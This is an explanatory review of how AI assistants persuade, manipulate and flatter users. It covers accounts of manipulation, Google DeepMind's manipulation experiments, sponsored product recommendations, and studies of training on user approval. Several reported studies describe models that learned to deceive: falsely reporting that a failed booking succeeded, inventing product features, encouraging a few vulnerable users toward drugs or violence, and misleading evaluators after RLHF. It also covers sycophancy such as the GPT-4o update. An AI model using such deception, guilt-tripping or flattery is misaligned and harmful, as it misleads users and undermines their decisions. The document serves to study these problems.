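Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, calls features such as fluency and warmth "honest non-signals". They are honest because the model really is fluent and does respond to the user's question, but they are non-signals because they don't indicate what they would in a person, such as knowledge or concern. Biologists use "honest" differently, to mean that a signal is reliable, and a model's fluency is an unreliable guide to its knowledge.

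Maynard argues that people discount advertising slogans because they know how little effort slogans take, but are less likely to discount fluent AI text because it looks as if it took expertise and attention. Slogans also usually come from someone with an obvious interest in a sale, while an AI system typically has "no commission to earn". The shopping assistant, however, does earn a commission. If its user doesn't know this, the assistant benefits from falsely appearing disinterested, so Maynard's description of a genuine but uninformative feature no longer fits.

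In *Honest Non-Signals*, Mishra (2026) describes showing the chatbot Claude a famous optical illusion, altered so that one circle really was larger than the other. Claude correctly said so. When Mishra asked whether it was sure, Claude apologised and said the circles were the same size. If a person backed down like this, it would suggest that they had reconsidered or noticed a mistake. Mishra thinks Claude only produced the kind of reply that usually follows a challenge.

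Some evidence suggests that readers rely on such features when they shouldn't. In *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (2026), participants tried to tell whether people or AI had written health advice. They used cues that suggested human qualities an AI author lacked, which probably made their guesses less accurate. The researchers warn that the same features may become less trustworthy in advice that people write, too.

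The psychologist Hugo Mercier has argued that people are hard to fool. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, accepts this for human speakers, whose reputations suffer over time if their confidence turns out to be misplaced. A model trained to please its readers can sound just as confident without that risk, so it may fool people more easily.

### Who would pay for a false claim

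Lachmann and colleagues point out that signals kept honest by the effort or resources needed to produce them are vulnerable, because senders evolve more efficient ways to make them. Language models are a more efficient way to make text. Penalties that receivers impose should keep signals honest for longer, since senders can't reduce them by becoming more efficient. But Lachmann and colleagues acknowledge that a full theory must explain why anyone would bother to impose them. A shopper who loses $20 on a poor blender, for example, probably won't sue.

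Citations make false claims easier to catch, which raises *p*. Kubsch cites a test in which a leading model, working without grounding in the literature, fabricated 44.5% of the references in its research proposals. A fabricated reference looks like a real one, so citations deter false claims only if somebody checks them. If one reader in ten does, the penalty for a fabrication must be more than ten times the benefit to deter it. Software can easily confirm that a reference exists, which would raise the odds of detection considerably, but confirming that it supports the claim takes more work.

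Even when someone catches a model's false claim, the model has no money to pay a fine. Its operator (the business that offers it to users) or its developer (the company that trained it) would have to pay. Marsili argues that language models are also not restrained by reputation as people are, because concern for their standing plays no direct part in what they write. Their developers do have reputations to protect, and Marsili thinks this helps explain the efforts to stop models from making things up.

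Companies can limit the damage to their reputations, though. Marsili describes people who repost a false story and later say they only reposted it. An operator might protect itself in a similar way with a notice that its assistant can make mistakes. Marsili also describes a network of more than 400 fake-news websites, where exposing one leaves the others running. A company could likewise run the same shopping assistant under several names.

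An operator that misleads users can lose them even if no court or regulator acts. As with the grocery assistant earlier, this risk deters false recommendations when users return often and can recognise a bad product. It is a much weaker deterrent when the operator has little future business to lose. HUN-REN's article describes animals that exaggerate their sexual displays when near death, and a company about to close its shopping service has a similar reason to push poor products. False claims might also make a message less persuasive, or a rival model might expose them, but experiments are needed to find out whether either happens.

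These penalties change what the assistant recommends only if they affect whoever controls its training. Suppose a shop runs the assistant and pays the fine, while a separate developer trains the model to maximise sales. The shop would like *x* to be 0 but can't retrain the model. The developer can, but its training reward counts sales and not the fine. The fine would work if the developer subtracted it from the reward. The developer would have a reason to do so if the shop could charge it for the fine or switch to another supplier.

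## Fifth view: manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning

Suppose the shopping assistant recommends only good products. When its user hesitates over a blender, it tells her that a parent who cared about her children's health would buy it. She feels guilty and buys the blender, which is worth the money. She is better off, she believes nothing false about the blender, she would still want it if she knew the assistant's policy, and the assistant has made no false claim that an inspector could fine it for. The sale passes all the biological tests, yet many people would say the assistant manipulated her.

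On the fifth view, they are right because of how the assistant changed her mind. Honest persuasion gives a person reasons she can assess, while manipulation bypasses or interferes with her reasoning. Philosophers developed this view for dealings between people, and much of the current testing of AI systems relies on it.

### Three accounts of manipulation

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018; revised by Robert Noggle in 2026) opens with Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans. He has tried giving her reasons, and he doesn't want to use force. He could still charm her, exaggerate the advantages of his plan, make her feel guilty, nag her, warn that her friends will scorn her, threaten to sulk, or make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. People call all of these manipulation, but philosophers have struggled to say what they have in common.

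On this view, manipulation influences people by bypassing their reasoning. If subliminal advertising worked as people imagine, it would change what someone buys without her thinking about it. But Tonya does think about Irving's guilt trips and threats, so if manipulation had to bypass reasoning entirely, none of his tactics would count. A looser reading, which counts any non-rational influence as manipulation, is too broad. It would include graphic warnings about smoking, asking someone to imagine being in another person's place, and dressing well for a job interview.

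Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, make this view more precise by defining manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how she makes decisions. The influence is hidden if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to understand her own choice. Persuasion and coercion, by contrast, are open. They think the hidden nature of manipulation explains why people feel "played" when they discover that someone has manipulated them.

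Their account applies well to online services, which can learn each user's weaknesses and adjust to them. They cite a 2017 newspaper report that Facebook could detect when teenagers felt insecure or worthless, though Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements. The account also separates two kinds of nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that is meant to influence it. A nutrition label works openly and helps people think, so it isn't manipulative. Putting the salad at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly is, because it influences people without their noticing. Susser and colleagues add that it may still be justified.

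The difficulty is that nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are usually obvious to their targets. Susser and colleagues reply that someone who openly guilt-trips another person has probably tried to hide the tactic and failed. That seems wrong in many cases. A teenager who nags his parents for a phone hides nothing, and the nagging may well work.

A second group of philosophers treats manipulation as trickery. Deceiving someone gives her a false belief, and on this account manipulation can also give her other faulty states of mind, such as excessive fear, undeserved guilt, or a fixation on something unimportant. The standard example is Iago, who tricks Othello into unwarranted jealousy. This account extends the second view from beliefs to emotions, and its defenders have a similar disagreement about the standard of comparison. Some call a state of mind faulty if the manipulator considers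 it faulty, as Chen and colleagues compare the receiver's belief with the sender's. Others call it faulty if it really is, as Searcy and Nowicki compare the signal with the world. The trickery account covers the guilt trip over the blender, since the user has done nothing to feel guilty about. It covers charm and nagging less well, because they needn't trick anyone.

The third account treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an example from 1986 in which a doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that she needs it, but takes it to stay on good terms with him. Pressure can't explain all manipulation, because a liar may apply none, and most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that some manipulation works this way.

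In 1978 Joel Rudinow joined the accounts with an "or", defining manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. That definition doesn't explain why trickery and pressure belong together. Noggle proposed in 2025 that both work by getting people to make mistakes. Someone who is tricked is mistaken in what she thinks or feels, and someone who gives in to nagging acts against her own better judgement. Others doubt that an exact definition is possible. Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation comes in degrees, depending on how closely it resembles operating a person like a machine. Anne Barnhill suggests that for practical purposes we should identify the feature of an influence that people object to and ask whether it is a problem. AI researchers have largely taken this approach, by drawing up lists of tactics.

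The phrase "bypasses reasoning" can be misleading, because many manipulators need their targets to reason well. A user who buys a poor product on the assistant's recommendation has drawn a sensible conclusion from a false premise. Massimo Renzo, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls especially sophisticated, says that manipulators exploit people's ability to act on reasons to make them respond badly to the reasons they have. His account fits the paid adviser better than a comparison with subliminal messages does.

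### Wrong even when it helps?

Noggle describes a case in which Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. Irving manipulates her into staying away. This benefits her and supports a decision she made freely, so on the first view it is not objectionable. Noggle thinks Irving may have done the right thing overall, but that helping her without manipulation would have been better. If so, manipulation is objectionable for some reason other than the harm it does.

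The usual objection to manipulation is that it undermines autonomy, a person's ability to govern her own life. *Online Manipulation* (2018), an earlier article by Susser and colleagues, makes this argument and describes manipulation as "the covert subversion of another person's decision-making power". *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply, argues that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so researchers would need evidence that online manipulation reduces autonomy. The philosopher Sarah Buss goes further, pointing out that manipulation normally leaves the choice to its target and that much of it is harmless or even valuable, as in courtship.

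These objections matter for AI testing because evaluators often treat a manipulative message as harmful regardless of its result. Evaluators can defend this practice without settling what autonomy is. A user may reasonably want to know that an assistant plays on her guilt, even if every purchase so far has turned out well, because the same tactic would work just as well for a bad product.

### Manipulation without a manipulator's intentions

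Susser and colleagues require manipulation to be intentional, which makes their definition hard to apply to software. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries different versions of a website and keeps those that sell more. It could easily settle on designs that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. The process resembles the natural selection that produced the viceroy butterfly's wing pattern.

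Philosophers have suggested dropping the requirement of intention, or saying that such an algorithm only does something similar to manipulation. Michael Klenk proposes that manipulators are people who don't care whether their influence shows the target any reasons to do what the manipulator wants. An algorithm that selects only for sales fits that description. One could also blame the designers for not taking enough care, even if they never wanted to manipulate anyone.

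Kenton and colleagues drop intention and replace it with benefit to the sender, as they did for deception. They call a language model's communication manipulative if a person registers something from the model and then responds in a way that benefits the model, for at least one of these reasons:

1. the communication bypassed her rational deliberation,
2. she adopted a faulty mental state, or
3. she was under pressure, because the model would impose some cost on her if she didn't do what it said.

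The list combines the three philosophical accounts, and its condition about benefit comes from Searcy and Nowicki's definition of deception in animals. That condition is meant to separate manipulation that a model's training encourages from accidental manipulation. If the shopping assistant's training rewards sales, its guilt trip is manipulative, because undeserved guilt is a faulty mental state and the sale earns reward.

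Kenton and colleagues admit that the definition may be too broad. It could cover a joke that depends on a moment's false belief, a novel with a plot twist, or graphic pictures of what smoking does. They accept this because they would rather know about such behaviour, even when it helps people, and then decide what to do about it.

The definition may be too narrow in one respect, though. Language models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of guilt trips. If a model trained only on the accuracy of its answers picked up the habit of making users feel guilty, and the habit did not increase its reward, Kenton and colleagues would have to call this an error rather than manipulation, though the user's experience would be the same. The distinction is less useful for protecting the user than for finding the cause, since a developer could remove a harmful reward in the case of manipulation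 but would have none to remove here.

### From definitions to lists of tactics

Three years later, Google DeepMind researchers and others removed the condition about benefit, so an evaluator using their definition doesn't have to ask who benefits. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, call a model's output manipulative if it is likely to change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour, does so by exploiting mental shortcuts and biases or by misrepresenting information, and is likely to damage the independence or quality of that person's decision. Kenton, Everitt and Susser are among the co-authors.

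For example, people tend to mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining the same thing. An assistant could exploit this by telling a user she will "lose" a $50 discount, when it could equally well describe the offer as saving her $50. Researchers can search transcripts for such tactics without knowing whether the assistant earns a commission.

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish the harm done by the process of persuasion from the harm done by its outcome. Either can occur without the other. Sound advice to feed a child a nutritious meal can cause harm if the child has an unknown allergy. A fitness coach may give a client good evidence about exercise but also shame him about his body, and the client may become healthier. El-Sayed and colleagues think earlier work paid too much attention to outcomes. They therefore map the psychological mechanisms that manipulation uses and the model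 features that contribute to them, so that developers can reduce each one, for example with software that flags manipulative text.

They are concerned about conversational AI in particular because a model can adjust its tactics to each reply, can change someone's mind in small steps over a long conversation, and holds far too many conversations for people to review. The last reason also makes an automatic count of tactics attractive.

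### The Google DeepMind experiments

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* tests these ideas. Google DeepMind ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, personal finance and health. The researchers separately measured *propensity* (how often a model uses manipulative tactics) and *efficacy* (how far its messages change beliefs or behaviour).

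To measure propensity, they looked for eight tactics that they call manipulative cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning another group of people
- making someone doubt the people and institutions around her
- making her doubt her own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

They took these from El-Sayed and colleagues' work, after asking experts in psychology and other fields which tactics most threaten people's ability to decide for themselves.

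Each participant began by giving an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, participants rated how strongly they supported a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they chose between two invented supplements, such as a fast-acting sleeping tablet that could leave them groggy and a slower one with few side effects.

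The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of three conditions. In two, participants exchanged at least five messages with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of moving them towards one option. In the first condition, the researchers also told the model to use particular manipulative cues. In the second, they gave it the goal but no cues, and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. The control group read cards that also favoured one side. The experiments therefore compare a persuasive AI with one-sided reading, not with neutral information.

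Afterwards participants gave their opinion again. The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if it moved at least halfway to the end of the scale that the participant already favoured, and as switched if it crossed the midpoint towards the side that the model or cards favoured. They also asked participants to act; people could sign a petition, ask to see a financial or health adviser, or give up part of a real bonus to donate, invest, or try a supplement. The charities and products were fictitious, as the researchers explained at the end.

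The table gives the share of participants whose beliefs changed, calculated from the study's counts.

| | One-sided cards | AI given only the goal | AI told to use manipulative cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy, strengthened** | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| **Policy, switched** | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| **Finance, strengthened** | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| **Finance, switched** | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| **Health, strengthened** | 58% | 50% | 59% |
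| **Health, switched** | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The AI was much more persuasive than the cards in finance and somewhat more persuasive in policy. In health, the version given only a goal strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did. The health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from focus groups. Participants also found the model repetitive and less knowledgeable about health.

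Behaviour changed less. In finance, 52% of people who had read the cards invested some of their bonus, compared with 60% and 62% in the two groups that had talked to the AI. For petition signing, the figures were 34% for the cards and 39% and 40% for the AI groups. The AI had no clear effect on donations, requests for advice, or willingness to pay for a supplement.

Results in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In health and policy, participants there were more likely to act on the model's suggestions even though fewer of them became more firmly convinced, so a test that measured only beliefs would have underestimated the model's influence.

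### More manipulative cues, but not more persuasion

In the policy experiments, 30.3% of the model's responses contained at least one manipulative cue when the researchers had told it to use them, compared with 8.8% when it had only the goal. Yet the two versions had about the same effect on policy beliefs and behaviour. Across all three subject areas, they differed reliably on only three of twelve measures. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* therefore concludes that using manipulative cues more often doesn't necessarily make a model more effective.

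The evidence for this is strongest in policy, because the researchers counted manipulative cues only there. Two of the three exceptions come from health, where the model told to use manipulative cues switched 55% of opponents and the other version switched 41%. Manipulation may work better on health decisions, or the instructions may have made the model livelier to talk to, since participants also rated it as more knowledgeable and more helpful. We can't tell which without counting the cues in the health conversations.

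The version with only a goal also used some manipulation. If manipulative cues were spread evenly over conversations of five responses, about 37% of its conversations would contain at least one, compared with 84% for the other version. The cues probably cluster, which would lower both figures. The experiment compares more manipulation with less, so it can't show how persuasive the model would be with none.

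The effect of a goal on propensity is clearer in conversations the researchers ran between the model and simulated users. When the model's task was to help the user decide, 1.9% of its responses contained manipulative cues. The rate was 22.3% when it had a covert goal and 64.5% when it also had instructions to manipulate. Simulated users behave differently from real ones, and the rates were higher overall than with people. Still, the increase from 1.9% to 22.3% suggests that a model with something to sell, like the paid adviser, may become more manipulative without anyone telling it to.

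Conversations in which the model appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to change what participants believed and did. Conversations in which it maligned a group of people or made participants doubt their surroundings were more likely to change beliefs. The tactics may not have caused these differences. The researchers didn't assign individual tactics at random, and the model may have tried guilt mainly on people who were already resisting. They also presented the correlations as exploratory and didn't correct for testing many at once.

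Manipulative cues are difficult to count. The researchers used a language model as the judge, and its verdicts matched those of experts about 95% of the time on clear examples. On a set of hard cases, it agreed with ordinary people only 57% of the time. When experts reviewed a few of the hard cases, their agreement with the judge was 0.15, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Their agreement with ordinary people was slightly below zero. The researchers take this as a sign that the judge is closer to expert opinion than ordinary people are, but 0.15 is very low. There may be no settled fact about whether a borderline remark is an appeal to guilt.

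### What the two measures leave out

On the fifth view, propensity matters even when its correlation with efficacy is low, because a guilt trip that fails is still an attempt to manipulate, just as a lie that nobody believes is still a lie. The researchers had also hoped that, if process and outcome were strongly linked, developers could predict a model's effect on people before releasing it by counting its manipulative cues. Their results give little support to that hope.

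Efficacy has a different weakness because it also counts honest persuasion. Someone who moved her money to the steady fund because the model explained risk clearly counts the same as someone who moved it because the model frightened her. The researchers acknowledge this by calling the measure "persuasive efficacy". They didn't score participants on whether they ended up better informed, and because the funds and supplements were invented, there was often no right choice. The experiments therefore can't show whether the AI left people better or worse off, which matters on the first view, or whether it made their beliefs more accurate, which matters on the second.

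The paid adviser could score low on a count of manipulative cues. At *x* = 1 it recommends every product, and suppose it uses the same calm sentence each time, without frightening, shaming or hurrying anyone. A plain false statement that a product is good isn't on the list of eight cues, unless the judge treats it as a false promise. The adviser's propensity would be close to zero even though its users lost 2 per session. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition does cover this case, because it includes misrepresenting information, so the fault is in the list rather than the idea behind it. An assistant that used guilt to press people to buy good products would have a high propensity but leave them better off.

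The study also collected evidence about hidden influence, though the researchers don't use it that way. They asked participants whether the AI had given them "a balanced and objective perspective". In the policy experiments, the average answer was 3.7 out of 5 for the model given only a goal and 3.5 for the one told to use manipulative cues. Both had secret instructions to argue for one side. Many participants apparently didn't notice this, so by Susser and colleagues' standard the influence was at least partly hidden, including in the many responses that contained no manipulative cue. Participants seem to have been more suspicious in the health experiments, where the averages were about 2.5.

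### What laws and company rules prohibit

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 combines a test of process with a test of outcome. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, but only if this causes significant harm or is likely to. Both conditions were already in a 2023 draft that El-Sayed and colleagues quote. The draft covered techniques with either "the objective to or the effect of" distorting behaviour. The final law keeps both alternatives, so a regulator can act without showing that distortion was the objective.

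Because Article 5 requires significant harm, it allows the guilt trip over a good blender, which harms nobody. It probably also allows a false recommendation that costs a shopper $20, though consumer law may forbid it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* notes that small harms to individuals could add up to a large harm to society, which is one reason its researchers also test for milder effects.

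The EU's voluntary 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation among the large-scale risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess. The Google DeepMind researchers say the Code, like the Act, defines manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. They argue that tests before release must also examine the process, because a model's behaviour is what testers can reliably observe at that stage.

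In September 2025, Google added a threshold to its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks from advanced models. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. This is closer to efficacy than to propensity. A model that constantly tried to make people feel guilty but never succeeded would stay below the threshold, while one that persuaded millions with calm falsehoods might exceed it. Google published earlier results from its manipulation experiments in its report on Gemini 3 Pro under this framework.

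OpenAI and Anthropic also publish documents that describe how their models should behave in ordinary conversations, where severe harm is rarely at stake. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, announces a version organised around five values, including honesty and human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises a model as honest and transparent if it tells the truth about its knowledge, actions and doubts, and as supporting human agency if it helps people better understand their situation and make their own choices. Neither value depends on whether the user loses money. Honesty would rule out the calm false recommendation, and human agency seems to rule out the guilt trip.

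The assistant's proper course is less clear when a shop wants it to favour certain products. OpenAI lets developers direct their own applications within set limits, and a shop may legitimately want to promote its own brand. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples in the updated spec have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A shop that pays for recommendations is a difficult case because a model could promote the shop's products truthfully and still help the user less than an adviser without a commission would.

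Anthropic addresses the means of persuasion most directly. In its January 2026 constitution for its model Claude, it asks Claude to change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments. Appeals to emotion are acceptable if they are accurate and relevant. That condition helps separate a graphic warning about smoking from a guilt trip, which philosophers had found difficult, because smoking is dangerous and hesitating over a blender doesn't make anyone a bad parent. Anthropic also treats it as a warning sign if Claude is influencing someone in a way that it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, or that the person would be upset to discover. This resembles Susser and colleagues' idea of hidden influence and the third view's question of whether influence would still work if the receiver knew the sender's policy. An open guilt trip might pass that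 check, but it would still break the rule that emotional appeals must be accurate and relevant.

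## Does what training rewards match what serves the user?

The first view depends on what the receiver gets out of a message, and under the second, a false message is manipulation only if it benefits the sender. Applying either one therefore requires knowing who the sender is. That is obvious with a firefly but not with a shopping assistant, because one company trains the model, another may run the shop, and the model itself writes the words.

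### Who gains from a recommendation?

The operator's gain is the easiest to see because commissions appear in its accounts. The developer earns money from subscriptions, from operators who pay to use its model and, increasingly, from advertising. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that Google places adverts around and inside its AI-written search answers, and that OpenAI has been testing them below ChatGPT's replies to users on the Free and Go plans. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) describes advertisers as wanting clicks and a return on their spending, while users want helpful answers and the platform wants revenue without driving users away.

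During training, the model receives a reward, a score that determines which behaviours become more likely. After training, it gains nothing from a sale unless the company uses the conversation to train the next version. The rewards from training still explain why the model behaves as it does.

These gains can differ. Suppose a bank offers its customers an assistant built on another company's model, and a customer asks whether her plan for a café is sound. If training rewarded praise, the model praises the plan. The developer may benefit because the customer enjoys the conversation and comes back, but the bank loses money if she borrows from it to open the café and the café fails. So anyone who says that an assistant deceives for gain should specify whose gain they mean.

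### Assistants with something to sell

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured how much an operator could gain by having a model promote products. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a Kindle book to receive afterwards. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random and called them sponsored. Some participants used a search page, and others talked to one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

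The last column of the table gives the average score across participants. Each participant's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were promoted, or zero if they noticed no promotion.

| | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promotion |
|---|---|---|
| **Search page, sponsored books near the top** | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| **Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions** | 26.8% | 3.6% |
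| **Chat, model told to persuade** | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| **The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels** | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| **Chat, model told to persuade and hide it** | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The gain to a sponsor is large, but the loss to readers is less clear. Salvi and colleagues offered participants a dollar in place of their book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between conditions. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points where the model had tried to persuade them, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it, and by 1.2 points on the search page.

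Because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, those books were no worse on average than the rest. A real shop might promote whatever earns it the most, so its customers could lose more. The labels made little difference, and the drop from 61.2% to 55.5% could be chance. Most of the sponsor's gain apparently didn't depend on hiding the sponsorship. But a reader who knows a book is sponsored may still not know how much the model has slanted its description.

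Users may be able to protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated an earlier study's experiments with sponsored recommendations on twelve models. A thirty-token request (roughly twenty words) removed the models' preference for sponsored products in every case except harmful products, where teaching users what to ask is no remedy. The models could evidently compare products fairly, but users had to know to ask for a comparison.

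### Training a model on approval

A model can learn to mislead people even without a financial incentive. Most assistants learn partly from what people think of their answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and training favours answers the second model scores highly. A company can also train on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users leave.

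Suppose the shopping assistant earns no commission, but training rewards it for each thumbs-up at the end of a session. Users are pleased to get a recommendation and disappointed to get none. In 100 sessions, the assistant gets 40 thumbs-ups if it recommends only good products and 100 if it recommends everything, so training pushes *x* towards 1, as the commission did. If users rated the advice a month later, the 60 poor products would get thumbs-downs, and recommending only good ones would earn the most reward.

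*RLHS* (2025) reports much the same result for a marketplace chatbot. During training on immediate feedback, satisfaction ratings rose steadily while customers' true utility fell sharply. The chatbot learned, for example, to claim falsely that a product had the 8K resolution a customer wanted. When the feedback instead took account of simulated later outcomes, utility rose and the chatbot told customers what products lacked.

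In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one task, the user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that only the assistant could see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the assistant admitted the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather.

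In another task, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by drugs, theft or violence. Most users rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% rewarded encouragement to give in, the model learned to recognise those users from hints about their character and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sound advice. Standard tests for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, showed no change in this model.

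Williams and colleagues also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the lies, but the assistant then relied more on talking people out of their trips.

The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment can't show how many real users would. It does show that training can find a few such users among many. When the researchers asked a trained model to write out its reasoning first, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, so this doesn't show whether the model had learned to pursue approval, the user's welfare as it had come to represent it, or neither.

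### Convincing people without being right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write computer programs. They then gave human evaluators three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program. They trained the question-answering model twice, once with a scorer that had learned from people's general preferences between chatbots and once with a scorer built for the task.

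| | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| **Questions, general scorer** | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| **Questions, task-specific scorer** | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| **Programs** | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved the accuracy of the outputs. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote tangled programs that passed the few simple tests evaluators tried. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models directly on correctness, accuracy improved and the wrong outputs misled people far less often.

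Later work has weakened this result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the original code cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions became unanswerable, so the model could not learn to answer correctly. The scorer had no access to the stories and could reward answers only for sounding right. When they repeated the training with the general scorer, using a newer model and full stories, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

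They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings, although they found that the code also cut off about a third of the programming problems. Carroll, who had co-led the experiment with simulated users, still expects training on feedback to create incentives to mislead. The 2024 experiment is now poor evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect. It is better evidence for the narrower claim that if neither the model nor its judge can find out the truth, training improves persuasiveness because it can't improve anything else.

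### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

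Before the release, users in a small trial liked the new version, and most tests looked good. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went with the users' approval. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April and began to reverse it on 28 April.

This is the clearest case of approval misleading a developer about a product people were using. But OpenAI made several changes at once, so its account can't establish how much the ratings contributed. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

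*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes another live experiment, which randomly assigned real users to different model versions to isolate the effect of training for "Love" reactions. Moderate training raised the rate of these reactions by 9.7%, and aggressive training by 28%. The aggressively trained version also began to end conversations unnecessarily.

### Does sycophancy come from approval?

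Recent evidence suggests that much of the sycophancy researchers have often blamed on RLHF comes from earlier in training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models whose developers had released a copy from each training stage. Three benchmarks measured how often a model abandoned correct answers under pressure, agreed with users' opinions, and protected users' self-image.

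Models first learn to predict text, then learn from example answers, and then learn from preferences. After learning from example answers, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. One model's agreement with users' opinions rose much more, from 81.8% to 93.5%, in a later stage that rewarded answers a computer could check.

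*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that a 2023 study found sycophancy in models trained only to predict text, but that another researcher could not reproduce the result with OpenAI's models.

Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training data may be more responsible for flattery than users' preferences are. On the second view, a signal is deceptive only if a benefit explains it, and a reward can't explain a habit the model had before it was rewarded. The developer's gain could still explain the habit if the company kept flattering examples in the training data, or chose to release a flattering model, because users liked flattery. Yang and colleagues did not test that, and they studied small models with public training data, so we can't infer from their results how users' ratings affected GPT-4o.

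### Approval now and judgement later

Sycophancy could harm the people who enjoy it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had judged that all of these posters were in the wrong, but on average the models told them they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

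The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. On seven-point scales, people who had talked to the sycophantic model felt about 1 point more in the right and were about 0.5 points less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

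Nobody heard the other side of these conflicts, so some participants may have been in the right, and an apology isn't always in a person's interest. A second experiment gives better evidence of distorted judgement. In it, 804 people imagined themselves in disputes where Reddit readers had blamed the poster. The effects were larger, at about 2 points and 1.5 points, though participants had no relationship of their own at stake.

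*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini under different instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the model ended up correct 81.9% of the time if told to put accuracy first, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% if told to be extremely agreeable. In a separate experiment, 200 people discussed topics such as the four-day week with these versions. They rated the accurate version 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the most agreeable one 4.47, and they were less satisfied with the accurate version than with any other.

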